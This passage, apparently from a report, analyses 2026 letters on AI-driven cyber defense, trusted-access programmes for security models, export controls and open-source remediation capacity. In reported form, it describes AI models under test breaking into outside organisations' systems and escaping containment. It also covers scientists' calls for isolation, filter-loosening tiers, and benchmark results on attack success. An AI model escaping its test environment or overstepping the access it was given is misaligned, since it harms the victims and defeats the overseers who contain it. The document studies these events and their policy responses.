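Two early reports describe a request that does not appear in the text on OpenAI's site. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* reports a request that developers give defenders access to their most capable response models during major cyber incidents. SiliconANGLE also mentions support during live incidents, and describes the developers' list of tasks as the longest of the four. On OpenAI's site that list is the shortest, and incident response is mentioned only as one purpose of sharing tools and threat assessments. The reporters may have seen an earlier draft, or OpenAI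 may have shortened the passage after publication. The missing request was more specific than most of the remaining ones because it specified when developers should act.

### Money, help and verified fixes

About half of the letter concerns repairing flaws. The signers ask governments and AI developers to fund this work, and they ask every group except ordinary organisations for hands-on help. The phrase "verified fixes" appears in the second principle and again among the developers' tasks. The letter ends with an appeal to fix the most dangerous weaknesses, verify the fixes and share what works.

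The narrower criticism that the letter lacks specific commitments is accurate. The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that the signers suggest no specific sums, and Axios found no commitments, deadlines or specific investments. TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* adds that the signers don't specify which of them will provide the money and help, or when. The letter names governments and AI developers as payers but doesn't set their shares. Governments and developers can therefore each wait for the other to pay while saying they support the letter.

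The letter's funding requests focus on the operators who install fixes. It asks governments to start with essential services that lack staff or budget, and developers to help "especially" the under-resourced defenders of critical infrastructure. It mentions the maintainers who write many of the fixes only once, when it asks developers to share tools, playbooks (step-by-step instructions for handling an attack) and threat assessments with them. Read generously, "invest in verified fixes" could include paying maintainers for their working time, which PHP's repair had needed, but the signers don't spell that out.

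There is also no request for software makers to fix their own products within a set time, or to keep supporting old versions that customers still run. The closest request, on patches and interim advice, is for security companies to collaborate with the suppliers of critical infrastructure. Another is for every organisation to "upgrade or replace systems", which leaves buyers to bear the cost when a maker abandons a product.

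John Gallagher of Viakoo, a company that secures industrial and connected devices, thinks the letter is too optimistic. He told SiliconANGLE that the technical premise holds up but that in critical infrastructure "the current pace of remediation is glacial", so finding old flaws gives defenders less of an advantage than the signers suppose. If he is right, the length of the defenders' window matters less than how much they can repair during it, and the signers estimate neither.

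### The signers' own measures of progress

The signers propose that security companies check whether these efforts are working by measuring "how many organizations are protected, how quickly attacks are contained, and whether fixes work". These measures are better than counting signatures or licences because they concern results, and the last deals directly with repair.

Whether a fix works is the easiest of these to establish, because a researcher can test it by attacking the corrected software. Fixes can be incomplete, as PHP's October fix was. The letter does not define "protected." A water utility might count as protected once it has an account with an AI scanning service, or only once it has repaired the flaws the service found. The number of protected utilities would rise much faster under the first definition. The measured speed of containment depends on when timing starts. Many victims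 don't know when an attacker got in, and the letter doesn't name anyone to collect the figures from those who do.

The letter also lists these measures among the tasks for security companies, so the companies that sell protection would be counting the customers they have protected. The signers propose no measures for governments or AI developers. They also leave out the time from a report to an installed fix and the number of known flaws that remain unfixed. Those two figures would show whether people can repair flaws as fast as AI models find them, which is the race the letter describes.

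### Who signed and who did not

The letter had 116 signatories on the day it was published, according to OODA Loop's *We have a limited window*. A copy of OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* from the same day has 128, and a week later OpenAI counted more than 150. The 128 include the four frontier AI companies, cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services and Oracle, and most of the large security vendors. Visa, Mastercard, Citi and several other financial companies also signed, as did several consultancies, General Motors, Uber and a conference on offensive AI.

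No hospital, water utility or government body is among the 128 signers, although they invited organisations "across industry and government" to join. Meta, Apple, Nvidia and xAI did not sign either. The critic on flyingpenguin went through the first 116 signers sector by sector and concluded that the people asked to act had not signed. He overstates this by claiming that no operator of the internet's backbone signed, since his own table lists Deutsche Telekom and Lumen Technologies, which run large networks.

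The signer closest to the missing hospitals and utilities is the Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit. It runs the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which warns and helps thousands of public bodies, including schools, utilities and public hospitals. CISA ended its federal agreement with the center in September 2025, according to flyingpenguin, so a public call for governments to fund cyber defense amounted to a request on the center's own behalf, though that doesn't make it a bad one.

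The table on flyingpenguin also shows a gap among the organisations that receive reports of flaws, number the flaws or fix them. The only signers it lists for operating systems and open source are Red Hat and Hugging Face. The Linux Foundation, the Apache and Python foundations, OpenSSL, the Debian project and MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE catalogue, are absent. The PHP Foundation isn't on the longer list either.

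An organisation's absence from the signatories is weak evidence of what it does, however. The Linux Foundation had launched Akrites, its shared repair team, two months before the letter, which is more than signing would have required of it. Absence also doesn't show that an organisation refused to sign. The critic writes that companies such as Apple and JPMorgan "declined" to endorse the letter, but he doesn't show that OpenAI asked them. Public bodies may also be slower than start-ups to sign a company's letter, whatever they think of its contents.

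A disagreement over how defenders should get AI may partly explain why Nvidia, Meta and xAI did not sign the August letter. On 24 July 2026 Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Palantir and dozens of other companies published a letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend and Anthropic did not. The following Monday Nvidia started the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose founding members include SpaceXAI, also known as xAI. The alliance wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". The August signers instead ask governments to expand trusted access, under which a developer decides which defenders may use its strongest models. Still, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed both letters, so a company could evidently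 support both positions.

The letter's "global" response also came mostly from American signers at first. The critic could verify the home country of 108 of the first 116 signers and found that 87 were American, six British, four Israeli and six from the European Union. The copy with 128 names is slightly broader and includes the Spanish bank BBVA and the Indian IT company HCLTech. The imbalance matters most for the requests to governments, since a European or Indian ministry has less reason to feel that a letter signed mostly by American companies is addressed to it.

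### A figure and a date from OpenAI

On the day the letter was published, OpenAI, one of its signers, made three commitments that went further than the letter, SecurityWeek reported. It said it would subsidise access to its cyber models for public bodies, non-profits, maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure; run a scheme in which authorised partners use its models to test companies' defenses and report weaknesses privately; and continue to publish security tools and findings. It did not specify an amount for any of these commitments.

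OpenAI specified the amount a week later, on 3 September, in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). It committed one billion dollars in subsidised access to Daybreak, its range of cyber models and products, together with training, technical support and partnerships. It aimed to have defenders use up the commitment within six months, by early March 2027. Water utilities, electricity grid operators, local governments and small banks come first, starting in the United States. OpenAI also announced a pilot with MS-ISAC to train public-sector and water system defenders.

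This answers the five questions much better than the letter does. It binds OpenAI, names a sum and sets a target date, although "targeting" six months is weaker than promising it. It is less clear what the sum buys. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* describes it as credits, access and training rather than cash, and notes that OpenAI has given no list price by which to measure the discount. OpenAI names no outside body to check the total. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* adds that OpenAI hasn't said how many organisations will join the first stage of the pilot.

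The Next Web suggests instead checking in March 2027 whether the number of organisations and workspaces approved for Daybreak has grown from 2,000 to 20,000. That would show whether access had spread, but to show whether anyone is safer, OpenAI would have to publish something closer to the letter's own measures, such as the number of effective fixes that participants installed.

### The encryption statement of December 2026

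In early December 2026, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued a joint statement on a much narrower subject. They said they "strongly support" new US government guidance on encryption, according to Arab News. All except Apple had signed the August letter, Amazon through its cloud division.

Encryption scrambles data so that only the holder of a key can read it. Much encryption relies on mathematical problems that today's computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. Large quantum computers, which don't yet exist, could solve some of them. Post-quantum cryptography uses problems that should resist both kinds of computer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued standards for it, and the guidance urges organisations to adopt them.

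The NSA announced that leading AI companies had privately told the government of "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some encryption in current use. Days earlier, Anthropic had said its models had found a new theoretical method of attacking mathematical problems that encryption relies on, and that nobody could yet use it in practice. In a second statement, issued with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA judged that recent AI advances posed no immediate and widespread threat.

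The agencies still see a reason to hurry, because adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can. A message that must stay secret for ten years is at risk today if someone stores a copy and is able to decrypt it five years from now. Outsiders can't judge how much the new discoveries shorten that time. Matthew Prince of Cloudflare said his company had been "briefed on something" but couldn't yet give all the details.

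Buyers can check whether a supplier has done what the eight companies ask, which they could not do with a request to "raise your security standards". A hospital can ask its software supplier whether a product uses the NIST standards and get a yes or a no, and outsiders can often test public websites themselves. The signers are also well placed to carry out much of what they endorse, because they make operating systems, browsers and phones and run a large share of the world's cloud services. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said that the organisations behind such services would make the changes, and that ordinary people only needed to keep their devices up to date.

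Governments have set the dates. American and British officials aim to complete the change to post-quantum cryptography by the start of 2031, and the European Union has agreed with its member states to protect high-risk systems by the end of 2030. Daniel Gardham, who lectures on secure systems at the University of Surrey, thinks 2035 may be soon enough for a small bakery. A European Commission spokesman said that proposed EU rules would build on post-quantum cryptography, so part of the recommendation could become a legal duty in Europe. The companies say that they are "working to support" the change. Like the invented Northbank's commitment to supporting defenders, this is too vague for anyone to show that a company has broken it.

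The December statement is easier to check partly because it addresses a simpler problem. Experts had already agreed on replacements for the old methods, and the remaining work is to install them. The August signers dealt with every kind of weakness in every kind of organisation, which no single standard could cover. They could still have named several standards, such as one for flaw reporting and one for login security, as CISA did in 2024.

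### The charge that the signers helped to create the danger

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that AI models under test had broken into the systems of outside organisations. One of these organisations, Hugging Face, later signed the August letter. OpenAI published its full report on the Hugging Face case on 26 August, the day before the letter. The letter mentions none of these incidents, although a summary above the article in The Korea Times says it does.

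Several critics objected to AI developers warning about a danger they were helping to create. In Engadget's *OpenAI, Google and dozens of other companies publish open letter*, Anna Washenko compared the letter to horror films in which the threatening phone call comes from inside the house. Gallagher, the industrial security specialist, said that developers who release ever more capable models while warning of disaster within months invite a cynical reading, "kind of like an arsonist selling fire extinguishers". A week later OpenAI gave the critics another example when it announced its billion dollars on the same day that it began to release GPT-6 Astra, which it had classed at the highest level of cyber danger in its own safety framework.

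The signers think AI helps both attackers and defenders. In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the Hugging Face incident showed how AI could make it easier for attackers to find weaknesses, and that defenders could use it to find and fix the same weaknesses much faster (Kumari, *Another AI open letter arrives, but this one is different*). Kumari thinks the letter improves on earlier calls because it addresses a whole industry and gives each group its own tasks. John Peterson of Sophos explains his company's signature in more general terms in *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, writing that openness and transparency make the security community stronger and that defense is a shared responsibility.

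The critics are at least partly right about the cause. The weaknesses listed in the letter are old, but Diana Kelley of the AI security company Noma Security told SiliconANGLE that AI agents make them considerably more dangerous by finding what people missed and combining known attacks at machine speed. She reads the letter as an admission that the economics of attacking are changing faster than most organisations fix their old security problems. The signers imply in reply that capable models would appear around the world even if one company stopped. That is plausible, but how much it excuses depends on how far behind the other developers are. A leading company would have a real choice about when attackers got such tools if its lead were two years, but not if it were two months. The letter contains no estimate of the lead.

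The critics have a weaker case when they infer from the signers' motives that the advice is bad. Most of the vendors on the list already sell AI security products, and some linked the letter to their products themselves. The password company 1Password, for example, used the occasion to point to its integrations with AI tools. But much of the advice to ordinary organisations involves no AI. Limiting permissions, replacing old systems and shielding what can't be patched were good ideas before any of these companies sold AI models. The requests to governments call for more caution. The signers ask the state to fund cyber defense and, in the next sentence, to speed up trusted access programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic run. The public money could easily end up with the companies asking for faster access.

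If the developers helped cause the danger, they should obviously pay a larger share of the repair. The August letter doesn't specify how to divide the cost. Its few phrases about the developers' own conduct, such as making AI agents traceable and sharing best practice in monitoring, don't mention the tests in which models escaped.

### The scientists' letter of October 2026

In October, scientists took up the missing subject in an open letter that lists 499 signatures. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, two of the best-known researchers in AI. According to the Greek technology outlet Infocom, the letter's main request is isolation by default, under which organisations that develop, run or test models capable of finding and exploiting software flaws should at first keep those models disconnected from the internet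 (airgapped).

If a model stays connected, the signers want developers to consider how poorly anyone can predict its behaviour when deciding what it may do. A model may pursue goals that its developers never intended. The scientists blame the break-ins on failures of ordinary security practice as well as on model behaviour, and argue that safer test environments could have prevented them. They therefore ask for stronger isolation and more research into making models predictable.

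They also propose an international body, which would consult governments and a wide range of experts and set common standards for containing such models. Developers would report containment failures to it, and the reports would later become public. This incident register would give everyone a shared record of failures in AI tests to learn from, much as the CVE catalogue does for software flaws.

Like the August letter, the scientists' call has no legal force and no reported deadline or budget. Most of its signatories can't disconnect anybody's model, so they are asking others to act, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft could have carried out part of their own letter at once. The scientists' requests are more definite, though. An inspector could check, for example, whether a test environment is connected to the internet. The scientists also propose a body to do the checking.

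An isolated model can't defend a live network, and its developers learn less about how it behaves in real conditions. The signers who call for isolation describe the balance between permitted actions and security as a major challenge, and the phrase "at first" leaves room for a model to be connected once it has passed stricter checks. A developer could therefore follow both letters by keeping a new model isolated during testing and then giving it to hospitals and utilities. The letters would still conflict over timing, because the August signers see the window closing and want defenders to have capable models quickly, while isolation delays that access.

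The summer's incidents exposed a weakness the register would have. Two of the companies that Anthropic's models had broken into learned of it from Anthropic. If victims don't notice such break-ins, the register would list only the cases that developers chose to report, and the most careful developers might look the worst. An auditor with access to test records could correct for that, but the September White House accord doesn't require a company's board to pass its auditor's findings on to a public register.

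## Access to AI models for defenders

OpenAI had been giving selected defenders access to its models' security abilities for six months when the August signers asked governments to speed up such "trusted access" schemes. These schemes give vetted defenders AI models, or model abilities, that the public can't use. Developers do this in two ways. They can keep a model off the market and let only chosen organisations use it, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Or they can sell a model to everyone with filters that block most security work, and relax the filters for customers they have checked.

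The filters exist because defenders and attackers often need the same help from a model. A hospital's security team may ask for a working attack to check whether a flaw is real, and a criminal may make the same request. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models therefore block most cyber work, though anyone can still use them to review code, patch known problems and look for flaws in source code they own. These filters are now the main difference between the public and restricted products. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2, which only vetted customers can use, and Fable 5.2, which has safeguards for wider release, as the same underlying model.

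Trusted access alone does not provide money, training or staff. Anthropic gave its first participants free usage credits, after which they were to pay 25 dollars per million tokens (fragments of words) that Mythos Preview read and 125 dollars per million that it wrote. Mythos 5.2 is much cheaper, at 8 and 40 dollars, but a water utility with access still needs one person who can direct the model and another who can fix the flaws it finds. Anthropic now seems to recognise this. *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (Anthropic, 2026) announced a programme that sends engineers, along with the models, to the people who protect power grids, water systems and transport networks. In it, Anthropic conceded that its earlier partners had found many flaws but that the risk had not yet fallen enough.

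### From chosen partners to an application form

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with an automated identity check. In April it added further access levels for people and companies willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* reports that early corporate participants included Bank of America, BlackRock, BNY, Citi and Cisco. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the American and British governments' AI testing institutes to evaluate its abilities and safeguards, according to SecurityBrief UK.

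By June OpenAI offered three levels of access, set out in *Trusted Access for Cyber*. Ordinary customers got GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Approved defenders got the same model with looser filters for work such as analysing malware or checking patches, which OpenAI considered enough for most of them. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for attacking systems that the user owns or has permission to test. Signing a contract was not enough to join that group. The same rules govern access to Daybreak, so Daybreak and Trusted Access for Cyber are one scheme.

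On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which limited access to Mythos Preview to eleven named partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The named partners were the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, the security vendors Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, and two organisations of other kinds, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Google and Microsoft, which develop frontier models themselves, took part as users of a competitor's model. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, which brought the total to about 200. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose participants based on the damage that an attack on their code could do. It estimated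 that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Security teams outside Glasswing could apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which loosened the filters on the Opus and Sonnet models but did not include Mythos. On 6 October Anthropic merged the program with Glasswing. Vetted applicants can now get access to Mythos too, and Glasswing members move into the highest of three tiers.

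Between these steps, Anthropic opened another route to access that avoids most of the vetting. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the danger is greatest when a user can steer the model directly. In August the company therefore let Mythos 5 run behind Claude Security, its own tool for scanning code, and began working with security vendors to build the model into their products. A customer of such a product receives a list of suggested patches or a security alert and can't ask the model for anything else. This could reach many more organisations than case-by-case approval, since a small company needs no expertise in prompting, though someone on its staff still has to review each patch.

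### How an application works

Anthropic's rules are the more detailed, and the table gives the version in force in early December 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work it allows | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
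| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Testing firms and in-house teams that specialise in attack | Organisations with authority to test such systems |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, longer at present because of demand | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires an individual who wants Defense Access to show a passport or similar document, and they may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number, and describe its security work. For Red Team Access, an in-house team also needs evidence of its skill and proof of a security programme, such as a recognised certificate or a bug bounty scheme that has run for at least a year. A small testing firm without an official accreditation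 can qualify with a year-old registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent reference or report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up independently and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile.

Anthropic can check who applicants are much more easily than what they will do. Applicants confirm that someone with authority over the systems will approve each test in advance, and Anthropic has to take their word for it. They also vouch for their own protective measures, such as multi-factor authentication and, in the higher tiers, background checks on staff. The US government's abandoned rule for software suppliers had the same weakness, because it relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves.

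Stolen accounts are a separate risk because a thief who takes over an approved account bypasses vetting. Anthropic makes users in the lowest tier replace their access keys at least every seven days, and planned to ban long-lived keys in that tier from 15 December. OpenAI has required individual members to log in with a hardware-backed passkey (a credential tied to a physical device) since 1 September, according to Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*. Yubico sells such devices and so has a commercial interest in praising the rule, but the rule does make remote theft harder.

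Anthropic used CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage cyberattack, to measure the effect of approval. Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten challenges under each set of filters, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Without approval, the filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34, or 68 per cent. Its success rate with no safeguards was almost the same, at 67.6 per cent, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

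Anthropic says these results give it confidence that it can share such abilities safely. The filters worked as intended for people without approval, but they hardly restrained the model for an approved tester, at least on these ten challenges. Real-time blocks still apply to some acts, such as deploying ransomware. Otherwise, safety in the Red Team tier depends on vetting, secure accounts and someone noticing misuse. The test also did not measure how often the Defense filters stop legitimate work, which Anthropic admits still happens.

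To detect misuse, AI developers need to see how customers use their models. Anthropic normally stores prompts and answers from Mythos models for 30 days, and people review the cases that its automatic monitoring flags. It exempts some customers whose data is too sensitive to store, which leaves it less to review afterwards. Anthropic is preparing a system that would monitor data kept in the customer's own cloud storage. OpenAI told early applicants that it might restrict some abilities where it could not see how its models were used.

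Both companies can take access away. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw it at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI's power is broader. The terms attached to its application form let it take any action it considers necessary to protect its services or business, including ending a customer's access without a refund. A customer must also compensate OpenAI if a third party wins damages over use that broke the terms, and the usual caps on liability don't apply. Public bodies that can't legally agree to this are exempt, but small private utilities aren't, and their lawyers may well hesitate to accept the terms.

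### Who gets in and who doesn't

Glasswing had about 200 participants after its June expansion. The Next Web reported that Daybreak had about 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces in early September. In June, Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if only 200,000 needed them, Glasswing had reached about one in a thousand and Daybreak about one in a hundred.

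Nobody outside Anthropic can work out what share of the Glasswing participants run essential services. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the 150 that joined in June. Anthropic said that most of them provide critical infrastructure to many countries besides those where they are based, and that the group included the power, water, healthcare and communications industries. But many of the newcomers are vendors whose code others rely on, and they may supply essential services without running them. Of the eleven partners named in April, nine are technology companies, one is a software foundation and one is a bank, JPMorganChase.

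This choice is defensible for finding flaws at their source. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, every hospital that uses the software can benefit without having its own AI model. The choice helps much less with weaknesses that exist only in one hospital's network, such as a forgotten server or an excessive permission. OpenAI's September 2026 plan is aimed more directly at such weaknesses because it puts water utilities and local governments first.

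Geography also limits access. The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic's June expansion included India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The expansion still left out most countries. In the same announcement as its passkey rule, OpenAI tightened access for organisations and jurisdictions it considers high-risk. This may also affect honest defenders in those jurisdictions who face the same attackers as everyone else.

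Independent researchers have a harder time getting access than companies do. Anthropic admits them only to the lowest tier, although people who hunt for flaws on their own have long been an important source of reports. A mistaken refusal can also be hard to correct. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a security researcher describes passing the identity check and still being told that the account was ineligible. OpenAI's support staff said they couldn't escalate the case. Anthropic had approved the same person at once. This is one user's account and may reflect a software fault, as the researcher suspected, but if support staff can't escalate a fault, the effect on the applicant is much the same as a refusal without appeal. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days and advises them to provide stronger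 evidence, but it also makes the second decision.

### The argument for a head start

Supporters of trusted access expect attackers to soon have models as good as those that developers now hold back. They argue that developers should give such models to defenders early, so that defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers find them, and keep the models' attacking abilities from everyone else for as long as the lead lasts. In May 2026 Anthropic described the result as an "asymmetric advantage" for the most important defenders.

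The claim that attackers will catch up is the best supported. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos quality within six to twelve months, and warned that some might release them without protection against misuse. Anthropic's own products advanced at least that fast. Opus 5.5, a model on general sale, scored 67.6 per cent on CyScenarioBench with its safeguards off, compared with 61.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1, which only vetted customers could use. If another company reaches that level and publishes its model's weights, attackers will soon be able to get around any safeguards, because anyone who runs a model on their own machine can alter it. There is less evidence on how long the lead is. Security executives who wrote to the US government in June put the best Chinese open-weight models only months behind the American ones, but they gave no measurements and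 were trying to persuade the government.

A lead of a few months helps only those who can use it. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla owns the code, employs developers who know it and can send the update to users itself. Other organisations lack one or more of these advantages. Quincy Castro, Chainguard's security chief, says in Poireault (2026), *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, that banks had told his company they were using frontier models to find flaws that they "are not equipped to fix". Chainguard sells help with that problem, but Anthropic had also reported in May that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws now limited progress.

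Software makers with enough staff can fix flaws first if they find them first, but other defenders often can't. Finding a flaw without fixing it can even increase the risk, because more people then know about it and the finder may have kept an exploit that proves it is real. If the defender had not found the flaw, it would still have been just as dangerous once attackers got their own model. The head start therefore does some good in most cases, but much less than the number of discoveries suggests. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Glasswing's partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Each of them still needed a fix that somebody installed.

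Even if defenders should get access first, the developer isn't necessarily the right party to choose them. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a way for the companies to control their most dangerous models while still selling them, and as a new source of power over the security industry. Companies that sell security products, such as CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, got Mythos Preview in April, while many of their competitors had to wait. Admission is also useful for advertising. In a press release that TechIntelPro (2026) carried in May, the email security company Ironscales said that it was the first in its field to pass Anthropic's verification, and that defenders now had more powerful AI than attackers. At the time, verification only loosened the filters on models that anyone could buy, so Ironscales got fewer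 refusals but not a stronger model.

Anthropic also has a stake in which products reach the market, because it sells Claude Security, which runs on Mythos. A security firm needs Anthropic's approval for any customer product it builds on its verified access, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept products that let customers prompt the model themselves. The rule is reasonable on safety grounds, because an open prompt would give unvetted people access to the model's abilities. OpenAI's rules in June were stricter and barred customers and outside users altogether. But a competitor whose product is rejected can't tell whether the reason was safety or business. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best home for such projects. That body could at least apply published criteria to its founders' rivals.

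Critics of selective access need to offer a better alternative. Early access for a few hundred organisations looks clearly better than either releasing Mythos Preview to everybody in April or keeping it in the laboratory. A general release would have given attackers access on the same day as defenders, when, according to Anthropic, no company had filters good enough to prevent serious misuse. Keeping it in the laboratory would have left thousands of flaws undiscovered until somebody else built a similar model. The case for excluding some defenders weakens as filters improve and open models catch up. Exclusion also does less harm over time, because defenders who were refused can use an open model instead. Anthropic's expansion from 50 partners to an application form within six months is roughly consistent with this reasoning.

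### The export restrictions of June 2026

Governments, as well as developers, can cut off defenders' access to AI models. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model for the general public, with filters that blocked work useful to attackers. Three days later, Red Hot Cyber reports, Anthropic suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all Glasswing partners, including organisations that had joined ten days earlier. The US government had ordered the suspension in an export control directive.

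In *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (2026), dozens of specialists asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the directive. The signers included Alex Stamos, product chief of the security company Corridor, and Jack Cable, who heads Corridor and had helped run CISA's Secure by Design pledge. They wrote that the government had acted on research in which Fable judged whether a piece of code was insecure. They argued that any model meant to write secure code needs that ability, and that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could do the same. They considered Fable's filters comically strict and thought it dangerous to take the best models from defenders while adversaries advanced.

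Two of these arguments are in tension. If other models do the job about as well, the directive did little to hinder attackers, but defenders also lost less than the signers implied, and many signers said they used several models every day. The signers could answer that defenders lost more than attackers, because attackers can switch to whichever model works, while a company that has built its scanning around one supplier needs weeks to change. The signers were probably right about Fable, whose filters already blocked most offensive use. Their evidence is less informative about Mythos 5, which vetted users had with fewer restrictions, because spotting insecure code is far easier than building an attack out of several flaws.

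The signers did not all favour regulating AI, but they agreed on conditions that regulation should meet: scientific tests developed with industry and universities, a democratic rule-making process, open enforcement with time to correct faults, and no more restriction than public safety requires. Developers' access programmes would meet few of these conditions. Anthropic publishes its criteria and offers a lower tier to applicants who don't qualify for a higher one, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has to give notice before withdrawing access.

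The government later lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations with official approval. A successor to Fable 5 was on general sale by October. A utility in Germany or India that wants the strongest tools now depends on the judgment of both a company and the US government, which takes part in reviewing every application for Specialized Access. Such a utility would be unwise to plan its defenses around a single restricted model.

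## Remediation capacity: how many flaws can be fixed

A team with access to a strong AI model can list the weaknesses in its software within days, but somebody then has to deal with each one. Remediation capacity is the number of flaws that the available people and tools can fix in a given time. It differs from the number of flaws found. It also differs from the time a single flaw takes to go from report to patch, because a team can quickly fix each flaw it takes on while hundreds of others wait.

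In May 2026 Anthropic said that serious flaws found by its model took two weeks to patch on average. If the 281 open-source projects that had received its reports had each patched one flaw every two weeks, they would have released about 600 patches a month. From May to November, projects released about 100 a month, even though the number receiving reports more than doubled. The two-week average is too optimistic because it presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched, which in May were 75 of the 530 serious ones Anthropic had reported.

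Maintainers check reports and fix flaws in the same limited hours, so a rise in reports can lower the number of fixes. For example, a project's volunteers might have 20 hours a week in total. Checking a report takes them two hours, one report in five describes a real flaw, and fixing a real flaw takes ten hours. With five reports a week, they can check every report and fix the one real flaw. With ten reports a week, checking them all takes 20 hours and leaves no time for fixes. In practice, maintainers would skip or postpone some reports, but those might include one that describes a dangerous flaw.

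### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic uses its own models to search open-source software for flaws and publishes a count for each stage from suspected flaw to patch. The November figures below come from its dashboard, updated on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). The main figures for 22 May come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post that copied them to a security mailing list the day after they appeared. The other May figures come from Anthropic's own update.

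| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates that the models produced | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Candidates that people reviewed | 1,752 (only those the model rated high or critical) | 6,376 |
| Flaws that the reviewers confirmed | 1,587 (same group) | 6,009 |
| Reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reports among these without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patches that maintainers released | 97 | 629 |
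| Reports without a patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

A candidate is any crash or suspected flaw that nobody has looked at yet. Six outside security firms try to reproduce candidates, judge how serious they are and write the reports. Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step", and by November the firms had reviewed about 17 per cent of the candidates. They confirmed 94.2 per cent of those. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of Anthropic's figures with those of its critics, points out that this rate applies only to the reviewed candidates. The rate also includes real bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, so it overstates the share of useful reports.

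Of the 6,009 confirmed findings, Anthropic had reported 1,862 after an outside check, which left up to about 4,100. Anthropic says it hasn't had the capacity to report many of the bugs it has confirmed. Others among the 4,100 probably repeat known issues, but the dashboard doesn't separate the two groups. Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports to maintainers without an outside check, in many cases because the maintainers had asked for everything.

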